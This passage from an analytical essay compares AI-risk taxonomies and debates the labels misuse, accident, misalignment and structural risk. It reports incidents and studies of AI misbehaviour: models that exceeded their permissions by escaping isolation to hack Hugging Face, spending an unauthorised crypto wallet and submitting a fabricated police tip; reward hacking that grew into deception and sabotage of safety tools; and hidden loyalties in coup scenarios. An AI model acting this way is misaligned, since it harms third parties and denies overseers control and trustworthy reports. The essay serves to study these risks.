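They then set aside two of the four areas, mistakes and structural risks. Mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering such as testing should work well. Severe harm from mistakes is also, in their judgment, much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. Structural risks are a much bigger category, and each risk often needs its own remedy. Those remedies tend to require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily supply.

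The first reason is about how likely the harm is, and the second is about who can prevent it. Shah and colleagues never argue that structural risks are less dangerous, and they expect some of their technical work to help with them. Readers who treat the paper as a guide to the most serious dangers will therefore underrate structural risk.

Shah and colleagues consider only harm large enough to damage humanity significantly, so their confidence about mistakes doesn't necessarily conflict with the disasters that Hendrycks and colleagues cite. Neither Chernobyl nor Challenger did that much harm. The two groups disagree partly about whether accidents with AI could become much larger than accidents with earlier technologies.

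The division is still current. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) called the paper the best place to read their team's overall vision. The division's labels are less settled. Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement of the paper used "accidents" instead of "mistakes", which makes it easy to confuse an AI system's errors with the organisational accidents in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme.

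### The trading agents in three schemes

How we classify the pension-fund crash depends heavily on the scheme we use. To place it in Yampolskiy's grid, we have to say when the trading agents became dangerous. The shortened trials suggest a design mistake before deployment. But every agent worked as designed, and the trouble began only when they interacted in the market, so the crash is closer to what Yampolskiy says about groups of safe AIs.

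In Critch and Russell's tree, a 10% fall in one company's share price is probably too small to count as harm to a whole society. If the crash spread through the market, it would count as "diffusion of responsibility", like the 2010 crash, because several firms had built their own agents. But if all the firms used the same commercial model and we treat that model as the technology, one developer is accountable. The crash then counts as "worse than expected" if the developer expected a major impact on society but no substantial risk, and as "wilful indifference" if it foresaw the risk and sold the model anyway.

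Under DeepMind's definitions, the crash is not misuse, and it is not misalignment either, because no agent knowingly acted against its developer's intent. Each sale could count as a mistake by an agent that didn't know what the others would do, but structural risk fits better, because correcting one agent would have left the rest selling. However, the other firms cut their trials short only because one had launched early. If the crash would not have happened had that firm waited, changing one firm's behaviour would have been enough to prevent it, and the crash is not structural under a strict reading of the definition. Shah and colleagues set aside both mistakes and structural risks.

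### Can an exhaustive tree still leave something out?

A tree can have a place for every harm, including those nobody has thought of, without helping anyone identify them. For example, Critch and Russell call diffusion of responsibility a hedge in case their other five types are not exhaustive, so it works partly as a residual category.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), which shares an author with the 2023 tree, sorts events that kill all or almost all humans by who intended to kill: nobody, states, institutions, individuals, or AI itself. The 2023 tree was exhaustive, but it had no heading for an AI's own intentions because its questions concerned only the creators. A system that turned on makers who had foreseen no danger, one of the most discussed scenarios in the field, would be grouped with the email assistant under "worse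 than expected" rather than shown separately.

The 2025 tree is exhaustive as well, but only for events in which people are killed, so it leaves out extinction through falling birth rates. Critch and Tsimerman acknowledge this and apologise in case the omission is a conceptual or moral failing. Their category for unintended killing covers every possible accident and side effect, but they illustrate it with a single story, in which robots gain legal rights and the machine economy takes over the farmland. Readers who remember the story may not look for other ways AI could kill people unintentionally.

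Gaps are easier to notice in a grid like Turchin and Denkenberger's, where the cell for human error with a jailed AI is visibly blank, than in a tree, where a branch with one vivid example looks complete. But a grid can only show gaps along the dimensions chosen for it. Yampolskiy's eight cells have no place for a harm that arises without any one system becoming dangerous, no matter how many examples are added to each cell.

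## Where do misuse, accident and misalignment divide?

Most schemes separate harm that somebody intended from harm that nobody intended. They then divide unintended harm by whether the AI system was pursuing the wrong thing or something failed. The three labels describe different parts of a pathway. "Misuse" refers to a person's intent, "misalignment" to what a system learned to pursue, and "accident" to an error or an untested condition. A single event can involve all three, so people who agree on the facts still disagree about which label applies.

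### From intent to harm

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes misuse as a series of steps called the "Misuse Chain". Someone with a harmful aim first needs certain capabilities, some from AI and some from elsewhere. The misuse then has to reach its victims by some route, such as a social network that spreads a fake image. Afterwards, the authorities may punish the person responsible, which could deter others.

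Something usually stops people who intend harm from causing it, and AI matters when it removes that obstacle. In spear phishing, the obstacle is the labour of writing a fraudulent message tailored to each victim. Anderljung and Hazell noted in 2023 that a commercial model could write 750 words for a fifth of a cent. With a toxin, the obstacle may be knowing which molecule to make. A model can suggest one, but the criminal still needs the ingredients and a way to produce and distribute the toxin.

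In a September report on people who abused its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) calls the marginal harm from AI "uplift" and judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an attack. But investigators see only the attack that happened, so they have to guess what the same person would have managed without AI.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that used a comparison group in place of that guess. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

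Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). AI users also tended to get further before they got stuck, with a larger share of them getting through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about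 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and novices may not have known enough to spot the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Models have improved much since then, and a trained biologist might get more out of them than a novice. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

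### An AI risk or a weapons risk?

If most of the obstacle is physical, it is reasonable to say that the danger is biological weapons and AI makes it somewhat worse. Governments already treat chemical weapons similarly. Anderljung and Hazell point out that much of the export control connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts the chemicals rather than information about how toxic they are or how to make them.

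Suppose the chance of a large biological attack over a decade is 10 in 1,000 without AI and 15 in 1,000 with it. An estimate of AI risk should count the extra 5, while an estimate of biological risk should count all 15. Adding the two estimates would count the 5 twice. Restrictions on AI models could remove at most those 5, whereas controls on laboratory supplies might reduce all 15. But if better models raised the total to 50, AI would account for four fifths of the risk, and a biosecurity agency that ignored AI would overlook most of the risk it is meant to reduce.

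So the attack belongs on both lists, and the useful question is which controls to apply. Restricting a model can hinder legitimate users more than criminals. Anderljung and Hazell think such restrictions are justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and the restrictions can target the dangerous capability.

### When the people in charge are the danger

Fraudsters and terrorists are outside the companies whose models they use. A developer can check new customers against lists of known scammers and close suspicious accounts. These measures don't prevent misuse by the people who run the company or command the army that buys its products.

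In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, names the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to seize power, even in established democracies. Every dictator depends on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this check.

A leader might obtain such systems openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country in a standoff with a rival rushes to buy robots to replace its soldiers. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which should come first when the two conflict.

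The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive who had replaced most employees with obedient AI could order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, until some of them controlled military hardware. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into the army's existing robots.

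All of this requires AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought published the report. Governments and armies would also have to be using the loyal systems before those systems could help anyone take power. Forethought describes how a coup could happen and has no actual case to report. However, researchers have built "sleeper agents", demonstration models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, which makes secret loyalty less speculative.

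Some current definitions don't clearly cover this pathway. Google DeepMind's definition of misuse requires a user to act against the developer's intent. If the developer's chief executive orders the secret loyalty, it isn't clear whose intent that violates. Nor would the system be misaligned with the chief executive, since it would be doing what that person wanted. Anthropic's (2025) report on the danger of sabotage by its models also leaves out this pathway, because it excludes threats in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central role. That limit is sensible for a report on what models do of their own accord, but it means other work has to examine the risk from executives.

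Forethought proposes remedies that would be unusual for dealing with criminals, including audits for hidden loyalties, security that holds even against senior executives, and a rule that governments buy military AI from several suppliers.

Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, uses "misuse" much more broadly, for existential risks that come from human decisions about AI rather than from autonomous systems. These include totalitarian rule, war, and the slow breakdown of a society that adopts unreliable systems too quickly. Anderljung and Hazell would not call the last of these misuse, because nobody meant any harm. Whether a figure for "misuse" includes recklessness therefore depends on the definition behind it.

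### From a training signal to a harmful act

Misalignment can begin with developers who have good intentions. Developers train many AI agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a substitute for what the developers want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program that was supposed to win a boat-racing game but learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the course.

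A model that learns to cheat in training may then learn broader misbehaviour. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of an experimental model trained on real programming tasks where it could earn rewards by cheating. According to International Business Times UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, the model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so. Such a system causes harm if it can act in the world and nobody notices and corrects it in time.

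OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported that in July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, several of its models got past controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Attempts to cheat on the test were one of the main causes. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible, and that training had then reinforced it. The test made the problem worse because 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the agents rarely gave up.

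OpenAI says only that the reinforced cheating may have contributed. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, is more confident. In an essay quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), he argues that a scoring program that does not detect cheating rewards it, which makes the same cheats more likely next time. On either account, the models had learned to get a good score by forbidden means. That fault is narrower than the goals in AI Impacts' takeover argument, which would set a system against human interests in general.

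### From an error to a failure

In an accident, somebody makes an error or the system meets a condition that nobody tested. The system then does something harmful, and no limit or human check stops it. This can happen without a malicious person or a badly chosen goal.

The pension-fund crash fits this description because the firms shortened the trials, so the agents first encountered a sudden fall in price while trading savers' money. But the firms knew which tests they were skipping, so it is debatable whether the crash should be called an accident.

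### Krueger's objection and Shah's reply

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger argues that both words misrepresent existential risk, or "x-risk". He says that calling a catastrophe an accident makes it sound unpredictable, which excuses the people who built and released the system, even though they should have known better and some almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests that someone malicious got the result they intended, yet almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expects something in between, in which fairly selfish people accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves.

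Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's paper on technical safety, replied that "accident" often does imply blame when people are talking about a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Shah thought that "structural", the word Krueger preferred, instead suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

Krueger called this a good point but still worried about the word "accident". People who hear it may conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that will keep pushing developers to be less careful.

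Shah has the stronger argument about what "accident" means. Steven Byrnes, another participant in the discussion, added that President Carter's commission on the *accident* at Three Mile Island blamed many people. But Krueger later explained that the main objection was to pairing "accident" with "misuse" as if every catastrophe had to be one or the other, and Byrnes agreed with that. Byrnes imagined a war in which each side's AI does what its generals ask and the fighting kills everyone. No system would have done anything its designers had ruled out, and neither side would have to count as a bad actor. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had already proposed a third, structural perspective in 2019 to cover what the misuse and accident perspectives miss.

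Some cases can be described as both misuse and accident. Rob Bensinger suggested that if someone tries to become a dictator but fails to align the AI, the result is an accident, because the would-be dictator's wishes make no difference to the outcome. Forethought's work on coups gives a reason to doubt this. A coup that relied on a secretly misaligned system might well succeed until the system seized power for itself. Safeguards against coups could have prevented that disaster, so the person's intent is still worth recording.

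### Disputed labels in 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents in which its AI agents misbehaved. Forlini describes all of them as misalignment, which she defines as a model failing to follow instructions or doing something that its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. This definition is broad enough to cover almost any accident in which a model does the damage.

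One of the 19 fits the label well. In June a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then treated the funds as "effectively abandoned". The payment is hard to call an accident because the model had identified the objection and gone ahead, and it was not misuse because no person had asked for it.

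A false murder tip is harder to classify. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a test Anthropic was running in July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved killing and had a form for contacting the Philadelphia police. The model filled it in, posing as someone who recalled seeing a person "matching the description", although the website contained no description. The tip was flagged as spam. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

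Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". On that account, an oversight by whoever wrote the instructions caused the tip, which makes it an accident. But nobody at Anthropic would have wanted the model to invent a witness, so the tip is misalignment under Forlini's definition. Google DeepMind's definition depends on whether the model knew it was causing harm, so if the model treated the form as one more exercise, the tip was a mistake. Another line in the instructions would have prevented this tip, but it would not have changed any tendency to make up evidence.

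Anthropic changed its mind about another group of incidents, four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. When Anthropic disclosed three of the cases in July, it called them closer to operational failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* still takes roughly that view, explaining the incidents by a false belief that the models had been given by accident.

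Anthropic later replayed parts of the exercises with altered evidence and reached a different conclusion. Claude Mythos 5's behaviour barely changed when there were clearer signs that the outside world was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It was much less likely to continue when given hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic now attributes the models' behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

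Each label fits part of the pathway. The faulty set-up explains how the models could reach real systems, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But the set-up does not explain why the models responded so differently to evidence about where they were. Anthropic also found no sign that any of them had goals beyond the assigned exercise, so these cases are poor evidence of power-seeking.

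They do bear on Krueger's complaint. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both behaviours in earlier models, but had never tested a model on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Calling the problem "accident" or "misalignment" doesn't settle whether the company should have foreseen it, which is a question about its conduct.

Outside records are no more consistent. In the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the Hugging Face break-in to a "malfunction". A later entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), covers the same break-in and a related episode, and gives the cause as "malfunction and misuse". These labels are AI-generated and do not represent the OECD's official views. "Misuse" is hard to defend here, since OpenAI describes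 the break-in as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Inconsistent labels like these will make counts of incidents by cause unreliable.

How a problem is labelled can also affect who handles it. After the wiki episode, OpenAI said in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications. It changed its approach this year because misalignment had begun to have new kinds of real-world effects. If a criminal had done the same things, the security team would have handled them from the start.

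Researchers can record incidents without agreeing on where misuse, accident and misalignment divide. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, scores 44 cases by how far the agent overstepped its permission and how much it deceived people. The scores depend on what companies choose to publish, and METR warns that public accounts of some incidents contain very little information.

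## What is structural risk?

Structural risk is the possibility of harm from how AI changes incentives, competition and power. For example, a new technology might make every government more afraid of its neighbours until a war begins, even though each government acted cautiously and every machine worked. Such harm is harder to trace to anyone than the Hugging Face break-in, where investigators could identify the models that did it and the company running them.

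*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues for this perspective on the grounds that the usual division between misuse and accident leaves too much out. People who use that division look for a person who abused the technology or a system that misbehaved, so they see only the last step in what may be a long chain of causes. They also tend to propose remedies for that step, such as guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits.

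Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as an example. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways contributed to its outbreak because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

We can tell the perspectives apart by imagining that one person had behaved differently. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, and a criminal without access to a model can't misuse it. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations, changing one person's behavior would leave the level of risk much the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

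### Causes in both directions

AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country being able to retaliate after a surprise attack. If AI could process enough sensor data to track submarines and missile launchers, a government might fear losing its weapons before it could use them. In a crisis, it would feel pressure to strike early, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war might not involve any AI system, yet AI would have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it is not yet clear how plausible this is.

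The conditions under which people build AI can also make it more dangerous. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

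*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) calls cases like the Uber crash "AI risks with structural causes" and cases like the nuclear one "'non-AI' risks partly caused by AI". The nuclear kind is easier to overlook, because someone listing the ways an AI system can cause harm will probably not think of a war fought with missiles from the 1970s.

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) uses research on complex systems to connect the two directions. It distinguishes pre-existing social conditions, features of the AI systems themselves, and harmful feedback loops. A loop might begin when one country fears for its submarines and rushes its own tracking system into service. Its rival then becomes more afraid and does the same.

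### Competitive races

Races are the most familiar structural mechanism. In an invented example, two companies will earn 100 between them from a new kind of model. If both spend three months on safety tests, each earns 50. If only one skips the tests, it reaches the market first and earns 70, leaving 30 for its rival. But each company that skips the tests raises the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points. An accident would cost each company 200, so each decision to skip adds an expected loss of 10 to both companies.

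If its rival runs the tests, a company can expect 60 if it skips them and 50 if it runs them. If the rival skips them, the company can expect 30 if it also skips them and 20 if it runs them. Skipping is better in both cases, but if both companies skip the tests, each gets 30 instead of the 50 it would get if both ran them.

An accident may also hurt people outside the companies, whose losses aren't included in these calculations. Bengio and colleagues note that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If courts made each company pay for the harm to outsiders, and this raised its loss from an accident above 400, testing would become the better choice whatever the rival did, even if nobody at either company became more cautious.

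Real companies can choose how much risk to take, and they can change that choice later. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) describes a loop in which one competitor takes more risk, its rivals respond by taking more, and the first then faces pressure to go further or drop out.

Safety can also erode in a company that follows all its own procedures. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) uses three historical disasters to argue that organisations can drift towards failure without negligence or malice. On this account, a laboratory could complete its model evaluations and still drift, because the same pressures affect how it uses them. For example, managers might gradually accept results that would once have delayed a release.

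Governments race too, and no authority above them can impose a rule on them all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from their speed. If those adversaries have the same policy, a false report that one side had done so could be enough to make both adopt the weapons.

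Competition does not necessarily weaken safety. Bengio and colleagues report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, although there is little evidence about how well these work over the long term. In the invented example, the result would reverse if customers refused to buy untested models.

### Processes that continue when the actors change

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch, co-author of the decision tree discussed earlier, generalises from races to "robust agent-agnostic processes", which tend to continue no matter who carries out each step. For example, if one person wanders off while a group is walking to a restaurant, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

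Critch describes several versions of the production web, a story in which automated companies eventually use up what people need to live. In one version software replaces the managers first, and in another it replaces the engineers first. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules loosen them or lose influence. Every version ends in extinction because competition keeps removing whatever is slow, including people. Critch wrote all the versions, so their common ending illustrates the idea but isn't evidence for it.

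Critics have asked why a company whose AI served its shareholders would destroy the water those shareholders drink. Such a company could be just as automated and efficient as its rivals. One possible answer is that each company does only a small part of the damage and would lose business by stopping alone, as with carbon emissions. That answer works only if governments also fail to act in time.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, suggests looking at the market as a whole by asking whether it has monopolies, what role regulation plays, and whether unions exist. Researchers can observe these things, unlike the intentions of companies that don't exist yet.

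In Critch's "flash war" scenario, two countries use AI to detect attacks and have promised to retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. A popular safeguard is to put officers between the system and the weapons, but this changes nothing if their orders are to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. More reliable detectors would make such an accident less likely, but an agreement to stop threatening annihilation would also help.

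The same reasoning applies to the pension-fund crash. It might not have happened if the first firm had waited, but we should ask whether another firm would have launched early in its place. If so, the race to launch was the problem. If only that firm was reckless, its regulator could have dealt with it alone.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could permanently lose control of their societies without any sudden takeover. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and cooperation. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, the second reason weakens.

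Firms replace workers with AI, and then the people who make decisions, because rivals that do so are faster. Wages fall, so people have less influence over what firms produce. States depend less on taxes from workers and on the cooperation of soldiers and police. AI produces more and more of the culture, which can now survive without keeping people productive. Losses in one area weaken people's position in the others, until people can't reverse the process.

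Rentier states, whose governments live off oil or other resources, are a partial precedent. These governments depend less on taxpayers and often give them less say, but they still need some people to run the oilfields and the army.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this might happen inside an institution. Human deliberation is slow, so an institution that competes on speed comes to treat it as a disadvantage and removes it, even if no one wants to exclude people.

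### Would people really lose control?

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), called this argument one of the smarter ones he had seen but was "very far from convinced". He questioned whether humans had ever been in control. He also thought that AI systems would have to collude against people, which Chinese and American systems seem unlikely to do. He expects AI to have many owners, who will limit one another's power.

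The point about collusion doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, because in their account each firm and agency can stop relying on people for its own reasons. Cowen's question about the past is more damaging. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* makes a related criticism, that the theory depends on institutions serving people well enough today for people to correct them. If institutions already serve people badly, the theory's proponents have to show what AI would change, and governance proposals that depend on people correcting institutions may not work.

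Tom Davidson makes a more detailed case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Even if nobody earns wages, the people who own the AI systems still collect income from them. They can have AI invest for them, and governments can tax that income. Since humans would have most of the money, they would also decide which culture succeeds. Davidson accepts that most people could lose power this way, but thinks it would end up with a small human elite. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading companies and states would lose power as well, if truthful AI advisers could warn them. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

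Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) had already described a pattern in replies like these. When he points out that workers will lose economic power, people answer that the state will redistribute income. When he explains why the state might stop caring about them, they say that democratic values will restrain it. When he raises doubts about culture, they return to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but each assumes that some other system still depends on people.

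This reply works well against the idea that taxes will solve the problem, but less well against Davidson's point about elites. Defenders of the theory answer that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain still collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends them. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war, deposition and the threat of both, which looks more like a violent takeover than a quiet drift.

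The two sides also mean different things by "aligned". Davidson imagines AI that serves particular people and tells them the truth. Kulveit expects powerful companies and governments to build the most capable systems, which would serve those institutions. An AI that serves a ministry may not serve the minister, let alone the public. The main dispute is probably whether the people in charge could still redirect such a system.

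They also disagree about timing. Davidson suggests leaving most of the work until later, because people facing a slow problem will have time to understand it and better AI to help them. Justin, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people can reduce structural risks only by understanding them well in advance. His example is petroleum, which brought climate change and belligerent oil states along with its benefits. Climate change partly supports his argument, since decades of warning have not been enough to stop it.

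*Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some early evidence from individual users. The researchers studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort someone's picture of reality, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. The researchers don't treat every act of deference to AI as disempowering. They see a link to the larger theory if human-AI teams express different values from people working alone but win business because they are more efficient. The study can't show whether firms and states behave this way.

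### Decisive and accumulative risk

People usually imagine an existential catastrophe as one overwhelming event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and also proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms from AI weaken society over a long period until a shock it might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2035 and called "perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust, economic destabilisation and rights. It unfolds roughly as follows:

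1. Convincing fakes and personalised propaganda deepen social divisions.
2. Criminals use AI to break into household devices and assemble them into networks that can attack infrastructure. Small laboratories design deadlier pathogens.
3. Governments watch their citizens constantly, people censor themselves, and trust in the media and public institutions declines.
4. Deceptive financial products and fast trading algorithms make markets fragile.
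5. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents at once.
6. Markets collapse and riots follow. Distrust makes it harder to restore order, countries busy with their own crises fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. But an existential catastrophe has to be permanent, and tighter connection explains only why a collapse might spread everywhere, not why survivors could never rebuild.

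The scenario also relies on a very large shock. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. To show that accumulation matters, we would need reason to think that society could have survived the same attack without the earlier harms. Kasirzadeh recommends computer simulations of these interactions, which could test this.

Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment are easy to confuse. Chin defines gradual loss of control as accumulated disruption followed by a critical event, but models it as people losing their jobs to AI until they can't afford basic necessities. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, no critical event is necessary, and a society could lose control while its shops are still stocked and its power stations still work.

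Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both theories for treating society as too passive. The feedback loops they describe only make things worse, whereas people who feel threatened usually organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička also doubts that events would follow the same course everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. The greatest disruption might come from conflict over AI that people expect but nobody has built yet.

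Jedlička's criticism suggests that a smooth decline is unlikely. It gives less reason to expect resistance to succeed, since the looms remained in use despite workers' resistance. Those workers could at least withhold labour that employers needed, and gradual disempowerment would take away that bargaining power.

### A source or a way of looking?

Clarke and Whittlestone say that structural risk is mainly a perspective. We can examine the incentives behind any harm, including a terrorist's access to a model or an engineer's mistake. We can therefore ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, or how much changing people's incentives would reduce it, but it makes little sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural.

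Clarke later became more sceptical and wrote that the concept mostly adds "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence, incentives or, often, a mixture of all three. A comment under the same post recommends a legal scale that runs from intended harm through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to unforeseeable accidents. That scale helps with Rohin Shah's worry that "structural" suggests nobody did anything wrong, because it allows that Uber's engineers may have been reckless even though they worked under pressure.

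A particular competitive race can count as a source of risk, because harm can start with it. "Structural" is more useful as a question about that source than as a category alongside misuse and misalignment. A taxonomy that makes it a category must either put the Uber crash under two categories or hide one of its causes.

### Can anyone measure it?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that no formal framework yet clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities include distinguishing AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and finding the thresholds beyond which people can't regain that influence. Until researchers can do this, a government's decision to hand decisions to AI could be evidence of either disempowerment or good administration.

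One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more support for its factual claims. Researchers could test some of the theory's claims. If states serve people because they need people's labour, governments should become less responsive where automation reduces that need, after allowing for differences in wealth and political history. If they stay just as responsive, the theory is weaker. A claim that humanity will *eventually* lose control is much harder to refute, because it doesn't say by when.

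Organisational drift is also hard to detect. Skipping safety checks is a sign of drift, but a laboratory that completes them may be drifting too. Researchers therefore need another sign, such as whether the laboratory releases models with test results it would have rejected a year earlier.

### Who could act?

Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can change the incentives for every company at once, if regulators have enough money and expertise. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, thought there were also "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics". Kulveit is less hopeful about what companies can do about gradual disempowerment, because frontier laboratories planned around technical dangers and may have little influence over the wider economy.

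Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as evidence that even rival countries can cooperate. Agreements like these require countries to share a definition of the problem, agree on limits, monitor them and credibly punish violations. States could perhaps meet those conditions for a race to deploy autonomous weapons, but they don't yet share a definition of gradual disempowerment.

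## What can go wrong between AI systems that are safe alone?

An AI agent may pass its developer's tests and do what its user asks, yet cause harm once it shares a road, a market or a computer network with other agents. Like companies in a race, agents can each make a sensible choice and still all end up worse off, often much faster than companies do.

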